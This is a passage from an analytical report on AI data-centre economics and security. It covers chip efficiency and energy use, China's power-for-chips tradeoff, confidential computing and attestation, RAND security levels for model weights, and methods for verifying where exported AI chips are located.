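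Defenders of the rebound argument can reply that the main effect takes years to appear. Cheap computing makes new products possible, and a survey of customers' reactions to this month's prices would miss them. Few people would run an agent that reads thousands of pages at the token prices of 2022. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, cites Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept growing despite efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged "additional novel AI use cases". But this is Meta's explanation of its own growth, and it does not show how much demand would have grown without the gains.

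Data centres can use more energy even as they become more efficient. Their workload rose by 340% between 2015 and 2022, while their energy use rose by only 20 to 70%, according to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026). Energy per unit of work must therefore have fallen by 60 to 70%. Greater efficiency may have caused some of the extra workload (the rebound effect), but people were also moving their files, films and office work online for other reasons.

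Rebound is the extra use caused by lower prices. To separate it from other growth in AI use, researchers would need price cuts unrelated to demand, such as when a provider gets more efficient chips in one region before another. They could then compare total use across all models in the two regions over several years. Golden and colleagues used a similar comparison to estimate how model releases affect the grid. But releases are a poor test of rebound because a new model is usually better as well as cheaper, and people may use it more for either reason.

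The test also requires a market with spare capacity. When chips or power are scarce, sellers don't need to cut prices, and total energy use depends mainly on how much equipment companies can install and connect.

### Output from a fixed supply of power

At a site whose grid connection cannot grow, efficiency has a simpler effect:

output = power available to the computers × performance per watt

The example site has 106 MW for its servers. If the owner replaced its 100,000 H100s with chips that deliver twice the performance per watt, the site would do the work of 200,000 H100s on the same power connection. The extra output would be worth about $2.1 billion a year at H100 rental prices. The site's electricity use would not fall, because the owner would use the whole gain to do more work.

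Better cooling can contribute far less than more efficient chips. Even a perfect PUE of 1.0 would give the servers only 17% more power, about the same as six months of improvement in chip efficiency.

Nvidia bases its sales case on performance per watt. The measure can be gamed, because the result depends on the model, the number format and whether the power figure covers the chip, the server or the building. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that it "can't be gamed". Nvidia also claims that its Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as their predecessor, Blackwell, which a buyer should test on the workloads the site will run.

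Whether it pays to replace working chips depends on whether the site is short of power. If it has power to spare, the owner can install new chips beside the old ones. Halving an H100's electricity use would save about $450 a year, which would take about 70 years to cover the roughly $32,000 price of a replacement. The old chip is worth running until the rent it earns falls close to the cost of its electricity and upkeep.

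When every megawatt is in use, the old chips occupy power that better ones could use. The time needed to recover the cost is then

years = C ÷ ((k − 1) × R × 8,760)

C is the cost of new equipment per kilowatt, typically about $30,000 according to Epoch AI. R is what the old chips earn per kilowatt each hour, about $2.26 for H100s. The factor k is the new chips' performance per watt divided by the old chips'. The table assumes that efficiency improves by 35% a year.

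| Age gap between old and new chips | k | Years to recover the cost | If rents halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.35 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 years | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 3 years | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

On these numbers, replacing one-year-old chips is not worth the cost, but replacing three-year-old ones quickly pays for itself. The calculation leaves out interest, output lost during the work and the cost of new cooling pipes. It also leaves out the resale value of the old chips, which would help offset those costs. It assumes the owner can get new chips. While memory is scarce, a company with an empty, powered hall elsewhere is better off putting the new chips there and keeping the old ones running.

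### More electricity in place of better chips

A country that cannot buy the most efficient chips can install more of the weaker ones and supply the extra power. China is the main test of this, because American export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cannot use the most advanced manufacturing.

Huawei's approach is to connect very large numbers of chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of them into one system, but Nvidia's 72-chip rack delivers 2.3 times as much performance per watt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. The table uses figures from Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* and Huawei's published specifications for a cabinet of its newer Atlas 950. One PFLOPS is a million billion operations per second.

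| System | Chips | Power | 16-bit PFLOPS per kW | Memory bandwidth per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 72 | 145 kW | 1.24 | 4.0 TB/s |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 559 kW | 0.54 | 2.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Atlas 950 cabinet | 64 | about 100 kW | 0.31 | 2.6 TB/s |

The newer Huawei system is less efficient than the older one in 16-bit arithmetic. It makes up for this in 8-bit arithmetic, where it reaches 0.59 PFLOPS per kilowatt, and 8-bit numbers are accurate enough for much inference. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, often limits how fast a model generates its answer, and Nvidia's advantage in bandwidth is only about 1.6 to 1. Huawei's chips may therefore use only modestly more electricity for chat and agents, but far more for training.

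China has enough electricity to absorb that penalty. Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* describes grid connection for new data centres as "a non-issue in China". Industrial power bills are on average 30% lower than in the United States, according to Bank of America analysts cited by The Daily Star. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, presents this abundance as a counterweight to export controls.

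After Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025, technology companies complained about higher power bills. Chinese chips are 30 to 50% less power-efficient than the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, according to Financial Times figures in Wccftech. The local governments of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia responded with subsidies that cut large data centres' power bills by up to half, but only for sites that use domestic chips, Il Sole 24 Ore reports.

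The commentator Ma calculates that, under simple assumptions, electricity for the same arithmetic costs about 40% more in China than in the United States, because the weaker chips used there need enough extra power to outweigh its lower price. If that calculation leaves out the Chinese electricity subsidy, halving the bill to account for it would put the cost about 30% below the American one.

Electricity is a small part of the total cost, however. Huawei now asks more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for its 950DT, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The price rose 20 to 50% in two months, or roughly $6,000 to $12,000. Five years of electricity for the chip and its share of the cabinet would cost about $7,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a subsidy that halved the bill would save about $3,500, less than the price increase.

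Chip supply limits China much more than power does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. At the Atlas cabinet's 1.6 kW per chip, Huawei's entire output for the year would need about 2.3 GW, roughly what the Fairwater campus alone will use. To match Nvidia's output with chips like these, China would need 26 times as many and about 60 GW to run them.

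The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. By Epoch AI's estimate, only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made memory of this kind. Another 750,000 use a slower type, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that no Chinese maker yet produced high-bandwidth memory in volume. According to TrendForce, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, estimated that even under very optimistic assumptions about its production, Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

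Some Chinese data centres have power but no computing work to do. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* attributes the many idle sites to speculative building and competition between local governments.

The strategy works on a smaller scale. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, and Alibaba and Tencent offered it on their clouds within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). But Huawei cannot make as many chips as its customers want, and China can use extra electricity to make up for lower chip quality only for the chips it has. The memory shortage should ease as Chinese factories expand, and Epoch AI expects the main limit to start shifting from memory supply to the weakness of each chip by 2028. Even so, it estimates that Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory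 that year as Chinese factories supply to Huawei, and 9 times as much computing power for each gigabyte of it. Electricity would matter more then, because China would have many more inefficient chips to run.

### Duties to report energy use

The European Union has the most extensive reporting rules. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 covers data centres whose computers can draw at least 500 kW, about as much as 59 H100 servers. Every year their operators must report their energy and water use, installed computing power, reuse of waste heat and share of renewable energy to a European database. The public can see only aggregated figures from the database. Operators must also publish information about each site, but they may withhold trade secrets, and sites that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

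These reports make it possible to compare buildings. Someone with a site's full figures could also calculate its average load. If the example site reported 106 MW of installed computing power and 0.8 TWh of computing energy in a year, its average load would be 86% of the maximum. But the indicators do not include the number of AI tasks a site completes, so a site with a PUE of 1.1 could be running inefficient software or leaving half its servers switched on but idle.

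The EU's AI Act applies more directly to AI models. Since August 2025, it has required companies that offer general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, though many open-source models are exempt. Companies must give this information to the EU's AI Office on request but need not publish it. Neither law requires a company to publish how much energy its service uses per query, or how its electricity use is divided between training, chat and agents. The IEA is asking technology companies for more systematic disclosure so that it can improve its demand forecasts.

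## Trusted hardware: trusted by whom, and for what

Before a company puts a secret model on somebody else's chips, it needs to know whether the people who control the machine can read the model or alter what it does. Trusted hardware can give outsiders evidence about this. The word "trusted" means little unless one specifies who is trusting the machine and for what, because the parties at a single site often want opposite things.

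### One rented cluster, four parties

Suppose an American AI company rents 1,024 accelerators, or 128 servers, in a data centre abroad. A cloud provider owns the chips and a local firm operates the building. The US government allowed the export on condition that only approved customers use the chips.

The AI company wants to prevent anyone on site from copying its weights or reading its users' prompts, and it wants correct results. The cloud provider wants to be paid, to find faults quickly and to notice a customer who is breaking the law. The building operator has to let technicians open racks and replace parts, and must be able to cut the power in a fire. The government wants to know that the chips are still there and who is using them.

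Protecting customers' data can conflict with both server maintenance and government inspection. When a server slows down, engineers would normally run a profiler, a tool that records what each chip is doing. On Nvidia chips in confidential mode, much of the profiler switches off because the recordings could leak the customer's data (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). The encryption that keeps technicians from seeing this data also keeps government inspectors from seeing it. Billing records reduce the conflict with inspection a little. Cloud providers already log chip-hours, chip types and power draw (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), and a government could learn a good deal from those records without seeing any customer's data.

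The parties also care about different kinds of protection.

| What needs protecting | What could go wrong in the rented cluster | Does confidential computing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of weights and data | a technician copies the model from memory | yes |
| Integrity of the computation | the operator swaps in altered software | yes, the customer can detect it |
| Identity of the chip | the provider passes off an older or fake chip | yes, through attestation |
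| Availability | somebody cuts the power | no |

Cryptography cannot stop an operator from shutting off the hardware. A customer has to protect availability with a contract and with spare capacity elsewhere, and neither helps much if the host country's government ordered the shutdown.

### How a chip proves what it is

Confidential computing means running work so that the machine's operator cannot read it or change it unnoticed. On a current server with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, it works roughly like this:

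1. **Root of trust.** The manufacturer gives each chip a private signing key that never leaves it, and a small piece of start-up code that nobody can change later. It also issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. **Measured start-up.** Before a piece of software runs, the piece before it computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the software changes. The chip adds each hash to a running record.
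3. **Protected memory.** The processor sets aside encrypted memory for the customer's virtual machine (a software computer that shares the physical server with others). Intel calls this Trust Domain Extensions, or TDX. The operator's own software never holds the key.
4. **Joining the GPU.** The GPU starts in confidential mode and agrees on encryption keys with the virtual machine. From then on, data travels encrypted between processor and GPU, and from one GPU to another.
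5. **Remote attestation.** The customer sends a fresh random number. The processor and the GPU each sign a statement containing that number and their start-up record. The customer checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the records with a list of approved software.
6. **Release of the key.** If everything matches, the customer sends the key that unlocks the weights. Until then, the operator has held only a scrambled file.

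The running record in the second step usually follows a simple formula:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next piece of software)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so malicious software that loads early cannot erase the evidence later. The random number in the fifth step stops an operator from replaying an accurate statement that the machine signed last month.

The chip still has to do its arithmetic on unencrypted numbers, and secrecy then depends on the hardware keeping everybody else out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most secure AI sites, reports a weakness here in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Blackwell relies on the Intel processor's protected environment to isolate the GPU's memory and check its code, so a flaw in the processor could expose data on the GPU. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024,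 avoids this by letting the accelerator control its own memory.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation proves that a chip with a certified key signed the record in response to the customer's request. That is enough to detect a counterfeit chip or firmware with a known flaw.

Attestation does not prove that the approved software is sound. If the program has a bug that sends weights to an outside address, the attestation will still be valid. The customer has to know what each fingerprint stands for, so somebody has to audit the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that fingerprint. Even careful approval can fail, because an attacker may combine several authorised operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. Thiergart and colleagues write that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

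Security also depends on settings. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) ran the tests in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* with Secure Boot, which refuses unsigned start-up software, turned off. They were measuring speed and state that they make no claim about security. But a customer who checked only that confidential mode was on would not have noticed that Secure Boot was off.

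An attestation records what the machine loaded, so an attacker who takes over a running program may leave no trace in it. It also doesn't cover chips that did not respond, a gap that would matter to treaty inspectors. Nor does it show where a chip is. That takes separate software, which some buyers suspect contains a backdoor. The whole system also depends on trusting Intel and Nvidia. Anyone who stole their signing keys, or could compel the companies to use them, could make a fake machine look genuine.

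Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the guarantees of commercial secure-computing hardware. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the manufacturers' threat models exclude physical attacks. Guards, seals and a vetted supply chain therefore remain necessary, and somebody has to check that nobody altered a server between the factory and the data hall.

Ansari argues that hardware for governing AI should be tamper-evident, so that interference shows, because no enclosure will withstand a determined state forever. That makes sense for counting chips or checking a declaration, since an inspector who finds a broken seal can stop trusting that machine. It helps much less with secrecy, because the model weights may be gone before anyone notices the broken seal, and the owner cannot get them back.

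Confidential computing is meant to let a company rent a cluster without trusting the building's operator, but the guards who prevent physical attacks normally work for that operator. The protection is therefore weakest where the customer most wants it, in a building whose owner might cooperate with a hostile state. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that host governments can also lawfully compel companies to disclose data. If the encryption holds, a court order to the operator would yield only scrambled data, but a state that seized the servers could give its engineers as much time as they liked to attack the hardware.

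The company could send its own guards, or run only its less valuable models abroad.

### What the protection costs in speed

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much performance accelerators lose in confidential mode. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, tested H100 chips at ETH Zurich. Wang and colleagues at Mozilla tested a single H100 in Google's cloud. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested a server that repeatedly swaps models in and out of one chip. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, tested the newer B200. They have a commercial interest in finding a small loss, but their paper also reports unfavorable results.

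Some of these papers state the loss relative to the slower, confidential run, which gives a larger number. The table restates every loss as a share of normal output.

| Study | Chip and work | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100, inference | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, inference with two models | 15% and 17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100, swapping models | 31–41% |
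| Asad and Grunseid | B200, inference, tuned software | under 1% to about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, inference, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | eight B200s, training | 10–12% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic. Most of the loss comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU a piece of work. One widely used program sent about 185 pieces for every step of text generation, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 and cut output by a third. A test program that bundled the whole step into one submission ran only 4% slower in confidential mode.

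Data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it, so a 100-gigabyte model would take about 29 seconds to load instead of two. The delay hardly matters to a service that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it explains the poor result for swapping.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs takes 10 to 18% of the bandwidth, and better software cannot remove this overhead. This affects training most because the chips exchange results constantly.

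The training figure comes from eight chips in one server, but a large run uses thousands of servers. Confidential mode blocks the feature that lets a network card read GPU memory directly, so data bound for another server has to pass through both servers' processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much overhead this adds. The overhead for the largest training runs is unknown but probably above 12%.

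If the same percentages applied to the example site with 100,000 chips, a 3% loss would cost about $63 million a year at H100 rental prices, and a 12% loss about $250 million. Making up the 12% would take nearly 14% more chips and about 18 MW more power, which a site with a fixed grid connection does not have.

### Five levels of security

Confidential computing is one of many security measures. The usual scale for the whole set comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. It draws on interviews with more than thirty experts and defines five security levels, each by the attacker it should stop.

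| Level | Should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic attacks | guarded buildings, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | tightly restricted software for reaching the weights, sweeps for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state hackers | confidential computing, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
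| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND also asked for two independent layers of protection at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible". The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the highest, where their views ranged from SL3 being enough against any attacker to no system being able to seriously hinder the strongest ones. Some also said the weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen staff had access to them, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

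If a connection can send out at most one megabyte a second, copying out an 800-gigabyte model would take more than nine days, during which somebody might notice. The same connection could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second. Some of RAND's experts called such limits incredibly useful, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The limits don't protect a secret that fits on a page, such as a better training method. RAND (2026) has since extended its framework to these algorithmic secrets.

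In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, turned on its ASL-3 safeguards, whose main security measures included limits on outgoing data. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says that the company managed this alone and at "reasonable costs", but that higher levels of safeguards might be impossible without collective action. Its earlier policy had committed it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company now argues that some of the old commitments make sense only if its competitors match them.

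In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, the Anthropic employee who led the revision writes more frankly that the push for ASL-3 built up the security team, but that the focus on weights may have taken attention away from less glamorous work that would have made the company safer in general.

Other companies had promised less. According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, as of 2025 Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for models of similar concern.

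The US government has started to write guidance. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft that identifies gaps in the security of AI sites and makes basic recommendations. The draft carries out a request for high-security AI data centre standards in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's note. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a workshop that month lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, a proposed set of SL5 requirements and a framework from the government's own AI standards centre. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends starting with today's best practice and moving up in phases to protection against states. These are drafts and proposals,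 and no company has to meet SL4 or SL5 to open a data centre.

### What the highest levels would cost

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes in the most detail what the top level would involve. It comes from a task force of engineers from AI companies, data centre firms and government. The task force assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion, and it wants AI companies to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

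Staff are the easiest cost to estimate. Under the draft, two people with the highest level of vetting must always be present in the protected areas, and everybody else needs an escort, including technicians from the chip manufacturer. Staffing one position around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people allowing for holidays and illness, so keeping a pair on duty takes about ten. Even 200 such people at $300,000 each would cost $60 million a year, about 3% of what the example site's chips could earn. Finding them is harder. The task force is unsure whether private vetting can ever be good enough against a foreign intelligence service, or whether the government would have to take part.

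Isolation has larger consequences for where AI runs, because the protected network has no outside connection and so cannot serve the public over the internet. The task force accepts this limit because it has in mind a company whose most valuable models do research inside the company.

Systems that handle the weights directly must also sit in a single facility, and data too large to send over the narrow outgoing link must leave on encrypted drives. Training across several sites may then be impossible, or may work only with methods that exchange results once a day. Microsoft has been doing the opposite by linking its campuses with fibre. At SL5, a company would need one site with enough power for the whole job, so a shortage of large grid connections would hurt it more than a company that can split training across sites.

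The building must be a continuous barrier, with radio shielding, filtered power and no windows, and all equipment must be wired. Every pipe and cable that enters must preserve the barrier, which takes a lot of work in a liquid-cooled hall. The task force warns that companies cannot add such features at short notice. A developer who designs them in while waiting five years for a grid connection might lose little time, but one who has to convert a finished building could lose a great deal. New chip security features are a separate delay because they take years to design, so manufacturers have to start early.

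Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities in the tens of billions of dollars. Any gigawatt-scale AI data centre costs that much, so the figure is little help in estimating how much the security adds.

Researchers would lose the most productivity. Inside the most protected area, nobody may write and run code interactively, and every program must pass tests and be signed before it runs. AI-written experiments can run outside that area under looser rules, but work that needs the weights, such as fine-tuning, cannot. These measures were the most controversial of all, and RAND's experts differed widely on how burdensome they would be.

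Running a finished model securely is much easier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites for inference only and says they could be built today with proven technology. They would use fixed software, very limited connections and devices that let data flow in only one direction. RAND was more pessimistic in 2024, but about more general systems, including ones connected to the internet. The sites are still only a design. RAND's next step is detailed engineering and prototypes, and it recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

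### Does security limit deployment?

Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, names energy and security as the two barriers to meeting the demand for AI data centres. Much of Lee's case consists of threats, such as ransomware and compromised suppliers. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), argues that sites that train leading models form a separate class because they concentrate so much value in one place. Both papers show that AI sites are attractive targets, but not that security is holding back construction. The tenfold growth of the AI sites that the IEA tracks suggests that it is not.

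Nevo explains why companies keep building anyway. A company bears only part of the harm if somebody steals or sabotages its model, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. If this is right, firms would choose to spend too little on security and build no fewer data centres, leaving the public with more risk.

The evidence fits Nevo's view better than the view that security is already a barrier. If security were a barrier, companies would be turning down sites that had power, whereas Nevo's view predicts that they would take the sites and accept the risk. In May 2025 the United States announced agreements to build leading-edge AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where the risks are greater than in the United States. Brookings describes those risks at length but concludes that none of them necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable,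 and asks instead which models and tasks belong in which countries.

Security could still be limiting which models companies run abroad. A company might put its older models in a foreign data center and keep the newest at home. Neither construction figures nor activity at the site would reveal this choice, and companies rarely say which models run where.

The burden would be far more visible if companies soon tried to protect themselves against states. The Anthropic employee sees no plausible way to do this within about two years, short of pausing development or deploying models only in very limited settings, and opposes doing either unilaterally. Security would then limit a company more than power or chips would, but only because the company had chosen to meet that standard.

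In *Compute in America*, a talk about building five-gigawatt sites in the United States, Datta (2025) of the Institute for Progress proposes that the government speed up energy permits for companies that agree to adequate security. Companies seem likely to accept, because the $2.1 billion that the example site would gain by starting a year earlier would cover the cost of more than eight years of confidential computing, even at a 12% loss of output. They would no longer benefit if the security measures delayed the opening by a year.

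A government could also require a level of security. IAPS suggests that a standard would let governments include security requirements in procurement and export rules. Many companies could probably meet SL3 with money and effort. But Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of leading AI systems and defend them against the most capable states, so a rule that required SL5 now would leave no eligible sites.

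## Proving where exported chips are and who uses them

In the example of the rented cluster, the US government wanted to check on the chips it had allowed to be exported. To do so, it had to find out where each chip was, who owned it, and who used it over a network.

### Why one answer is not enough

Suppose a company registered in Singapore buys a rack of Nvidia chips and installs it in Malaysia. An inspector can visit and find every chip in place, but the visit does not show who controls the company, which may belong to a Chinese firm through a chain of holding companies. Even if the owners are Singaporean, they may rent the rack to a laboratory in Beijing, which can use it over the internet. And even if the owners and customers are all approved, someone may have shipped half the chips to Shenzhen since the inspection.

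| Question | Typical evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | signal delay, site visits, video | a barred company rents it remotely |
| Who owns it? | company registers, sales records | the chip has left the building |
| Who uses it? | contracts, payments, usage logs | the customer is working for somebody else |

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, uses "end user" for both buyers and renters, and also asks what the user is doing with the chip. That question is the hardest to check from outside, because a customer's declared purpose can be compared with its public business records but not easily with the programs it runs.

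Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and smugglers exploit this. Erich Grunewald of IAPS describes the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Chips enter Malaysia or another third country legally, then a shell company relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* that Epoch AI estimates about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 by routes meant to hide their destination. Nvidia has described the diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists as insignificant. Both could be right, because Nvidia's statement covers only the cases that came to light, while Epoch AI tries to estimate the total.

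Renting lets a company use chips in another country without smuggling them. Training leaves traces in a model's weights of how the chips were set up. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, studied the published weights of several Chinese models and found evidence that DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States bans exports of these chips to China. But the traces cannot show whether the chips were in Shanghai or in a Malaysian data centre with a legal owner, so they don't establish that anybody broke the law.

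### Distance from delay

The leading method of checking location uses the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and a reply has to travel both ways:

greatest possible distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds therefore comes from no more than about 400 km away. The check works like this:

1. A "landmark" server at a known address sends a fresh random number to the chip.
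2. The chip signs the number with its private key, as in remote attestation, and returns it.
3. The server checks the signature and converts the delay into a distance.
4. Landmarks elsewhere repeat the test, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

A reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds could come from Malaysia, Singapore or Sumatra, so it cannot confirm the exact address. But it does rule out China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 1,900 km away and a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. Ruling out China is much harder in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. Only a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds would rule it out there, and ordinary network equipment can easily add that much delay.

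A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves little because internet traffic takes detours and waits at routers. A chip 50 km away can seem to be 500 km away. To pass the test, an honest owner needs a nearby landmark and a good connection to it.

Satellite positioning is precise but poorly suited to verifying where chips are. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for signal delay, but equipment to fake a GPS signal costs as little as $200. GPS signals also often fail to penetrate data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

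IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only, delay-based location system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. One million dollars is about the price of 31 H100s, or $10 per chip if the system covered 100,000 of them. The estimate excludes investigating chips that fail the test, which could easily cost more than the servers.

Many failed location checks would have innocent causes. A chip cannot reply while it is in a shipping container or a warehouse, so a landmark server could not have distinguished Amazon's racks that were waiting for power from stolen ones. Avellar suggests using delay checks as a first filter, then a video inspection or a site visit when something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator can stage it or fake it with AI.

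Delay checks were designed for chips held by commercial buyers. IAPS accepts that moderately and highly capable attackers could manipulate the checks, but still expects them to deter most smugglers. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are weaker than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that the operator of a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips at once. This is a good argument that the checks would work against shell companies, but a weaker one for a government that seizes a whole site.

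### A fingerprint in place of a key

A delay check measures the distance to whatever signed the reply. If somebody extracted a chip's signing key, another device could sign the reply while the chip was elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by its physical quirks, which nobody can copy out like a key.

Every chip has tiny manufacturing differences that can be used to identify it. In the test program, a GPU's processing cores race to add one to a shared counter, and these differences affect the order in which they reach it. That order, over many rounds, is the chip's fingerprint. A random number (the seed) decides which threads race and how long each waits first, so every seed gives a different fingerprint, and the fingerprint for one seed can't be reused to answer another. Before the sale, the manufacturer would record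 each chip's fingerprints for many seeds. Afterwards, a landmark server would send the chip one of those seeds and compare the result with the recorded fingerprint.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. For every chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the factory record and the other two as later checks. They then matched each check to the closest record.

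| Method | Correct matches | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run per check | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Better of two runs | 100% | 98.5–100% |

These are good results for 24 chips, but a regulator would have to check far more. An error rate of 1.2% would misidentify 1,200 chips out of 100,000 in every round of checks. The perfect score for paired runs is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5%, and a larger set would contain more chips similar enough to confuse. However, a regulator usually knows which chip is supposed to be replying, and confirming one chip's identity is easier than identifying it among many.

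The running time is a more awkward problem, because each run took about 2.9 seconds and location checks depend on milliseconds. If the program finished 1% earlier than expected, a signal could travel 2,900 km and back in the 29 milliseconds saved. The fingerprint could then confirm which chip replied but give little evidence of where it was. Tee and Happel list timing among the requirements, along with proof that fingerprints stay the same after shipping, restarts and temperature changes, and that nobody can simulate a chip quickly enough to imitate it. They call their program a proof of concept, and I don't expect it to replace keys soon.

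### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reports where its chips are, in 2025 to help customers monitor their GPUs. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States (younger companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) will have to use the tool. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the purpose is "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". The tool covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs in use. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

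The customer installs an open-source program on each server. The program reads operating data without changing anything and sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the program also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. It works on older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but without that check. Many of the chips already abroad are Hoppers, so the program offers weaker evidence of their identity.

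Nvidia has not said when the requirement takes effect or how the tool will establish location during an audit. It also has not disclosed a penalty for neoclouds that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It could penalize them by declining to sell them more chips.

The 100,000 GPUs covered so far are less than 2% of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone. A smuggler would not install the tool, so it could expose smuggling only if Nvidia kept a list of the chips that should be reporting and followed up on any that did not. This is why IAPS wants location checks combined with a central register of chips. Because Nvidia profits from the sales, the government would need some way to check its work.

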